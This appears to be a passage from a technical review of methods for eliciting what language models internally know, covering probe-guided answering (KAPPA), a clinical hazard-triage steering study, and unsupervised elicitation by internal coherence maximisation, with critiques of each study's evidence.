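Information that a probe reads can at least partly control the answer. On *TruthfulQA*, KAPPA beat a fixed steering vector for both models. It also raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 71.6% to 77.7%.

But KAPPA passes on the output of a probe, a classifier trained on correct answers, which may have learned more than the model represented as true. About half of the stereotype questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, because the passage doesn't give enough information to decide. On the two sets of stereotype questions, Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. Much of that gap may be a bias against choosing "undetermined". A simpler correction, like the one-number threshold repair for Qwen3-0.6B, might reduce it.

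There was also little to recover on two sets of ordinary science questions, where the knowledge probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Park and colleagues explain the gap by the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 60° to 80° in the middle layers and almost 90° in the late ones. For Llama, datasets with larger angles had lower agreement. But as with earlier truth probes, two probes can classify similarly despite a large angle, so this correlation doesn't establish that the angle causes the errors. Probes trained on one dataset usually didn't help on another, except when the tasks needed similar skills.

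Park and colleagues didn't compare KAPPA with a prompt containing worked examples, but their results show that changing the question format can have a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B got 47.8% of the mathematics questions right when it had to pick an option and 91.6% when it could answer freely, presumably because it could write out its working. KAPPA raised the first figure by a percentage point or two and slightly lowered the second. On *TruthfulQA* questions without options, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

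### The clinical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that edits can't reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct answers. The researchers gave models 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard requiring action. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme. Three physicians judged that 144 messages contained a hazard. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

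Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous messages from benign ones with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. They overrode the values of 20 concepts associated with each kind of hazard.
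- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen's layer 14 and set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards.
- Activation patching subtracted Qwen's average hidden state for missed hazards from its average for detected ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22.
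- The "truthfulness separator vector" came from the same subtraction at layer 23.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, high values typical of detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
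| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The concept-steering results cover only the physician-written messages. The strongest separator vector gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but 60 of the 79 misses remained.

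Basu and colleagues also tried a safety prompt on Steerling-8B, telling the model to pay careful attention to signs of urgency, such as drug interactions, allergic reactions and suicidal thoughts. They report how many misses this corrected only as a bar in a chart, and they don't report how many detections were lost. They didn't try the prompt on Qwen, the model with the accurate probe, so their study provides no evidence about whether a prompt could have got Qwen to use the information that probe found.

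### How large the gap was

The study reports a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the detection rate of 45% from the AUC of 98%. But these are different quantities, because a detection rate depends on the threshold and ignores false alarms. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers searched the replies for listed phrases. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which matched none of them. A better search raised its detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so Qwen had flagged at least 40 of the hazards first counted as missed. Another 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, for which "call 911" or "call your doctor" would often be the wrong response.

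The probe's task was easier than its AUC suggests, because hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written messages but only 12 of the 200 real ones. If a random hazard is paired with a random benign message, the hazard is physician-written and the benign message is real in about 67% of pairs, and a classifier that uses only the source ranks these correctly. In about 30% of pairs, both messages have the same source, and it ranks half of them correctly by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.83 (0.67 + 0.30/2, calculated with unrounded percentages). It would also classify 80% of the messages correctly, more than Qwen did.

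The study reports the models' detection rates for each source, but the probe's results only for all the messages together. The overall AUC still limits how badly the probe could have done within each source. The probe ranked only about 1.8% of all pairs wrongly. Pairs of physician-written messages make up 24% of the total, so even if every error fell among them, the AUC there would be about 0.92, which means source alone can't explain the result. But pairs of real messages make up only 6% of the total, so the AUC for real messages could be as low as 0.70.

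Even within the physician-written messages, the probe may have relied on wording. It used hidden states averaged over the whole message, and its AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. A classifier that counts words might do nearly as well, but the study didn't report one. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Qwen represented a message as hazardous but didn't use that information in its response.

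### Whether the information was unusable or the edits were poor

The failed edits don't show that the information was unusable, and each has a simpler explanation.

Steerling-8B's answers were close to random, so there was little ability for an intervention to recover. It flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign messages. After the researchers set random concepts to 0, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected. Almost any disturbance to such a model seems likely to correct some answers and spoil others. The study reports no probe on this model, so there is no evidence that it held better information than it expressed.

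Feature steering changed no classification in any condition, even when it used random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, because information can bypass a single layer. But the edit changed the running total that every later layer receives, so those layers couldn't bypass it. The edit may have been too small, or may not have taken effect. Checking whether it changed the hidden states in later layers would have helped settle this.

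Activation patching and the separator vector were almost the same method, applied one layer apart. Their direction points from missed hazards to detected ones, so it may partly represent a tendency to use the listed phrases. Adding it to every message could simply make those phrases more common, just as steering towards "incorrect" made Llama retract both right and wrong answers. Basu and colleagues don't report how often the edits caused new false alarms on benign messages, which would reveal this. They also calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which favours the method. But the net gain was still rising at the highest strength they tried, so stronger edits might have corrected more.

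A better test would adjust each message according to its own probe score, as KAPPA does for each question. It would use messages the probe hadn't seen, count false alarms, and judge replies by their meaning. If the adjustments failed while the probe still worked on real messages, the case that the model couldn't use the information would be stronger. Even then, people could use it by running the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, as Basu and colleagues suggest.

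### Training a model on its own judgements

Fine-tuning usually needs correct labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, get around this by training a base model on labels it generates itself. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set the score

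U = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model could predict each label from the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. Without this penalty, the search could label everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

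1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given those already labelled.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the result if U rises. If U falls, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T shrinks over time. This lets the search escape a poor start but makes it stricter later.
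5. When the search is finished, fine-tune the model on the labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging proposed answers to *TruthfulQA* questions, checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 8B for the math problems and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks.

| Accuracy | *TruthfulQA* | GSM8K | Alpaca |
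|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | about 60% | about 48% | about 50% |
| CCS | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own labels (ICM) | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on labels from human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched correct labels and slightly beat ordinary human labels. In another test, judging which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while people reached about 60%.

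Wen and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4. They used it to train a reward model, which scores replies, and used that to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The reward model was less accurate than one trained on the same number of human labels. So a model's own judgements can replace many human labels, but careful human labels may still contain information the model lacks.

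The comparison with prompting is less impressive than it looks in the table. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested simple alternatives on the same tasks. A few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, so the examples must have helped in another way, perhaps by making the task clear. Using the model's own answers as labels in the next prompt closed more of the gap. The original prompt also ended with an unnecessary space, which made the models do worse.

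The *TruthfulQA* figure is doubtful for another reason. The check for contradictions used information about which answers to a question shared a correct label. If one answer was obviously false, the search could label others false too, even if the model was unsure about them. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although the original researchers confirmed the settings.

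Correct labels also had an advantage when there were more of them. On GSM8K and Alpaca, using the full training sets raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Some of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from teaching the model something new.

ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on poems where the "better" one always mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. Anthropic adds that the basic method doesn't work with long inputs, because it needs many examples in one prompt. For the Claude experiment, Wen and colleagues used a variant that replaced those examples with fine-tuning.

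Truth may not be the most prominent concept either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts and probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The result shows that asking about correctness in the prompt doesn't ensure that a method finds it, though a model of this size may lack the information to judge many political claims.

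The methods were also too confident on questions without a factual answer. Their scores for political value judgements were about as extreme as those for solutions to mathematics problems. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so ICM might do better. But ICM rewards labels that predict one another, and labels based on political leaning could predict one another just as well as true labels do.
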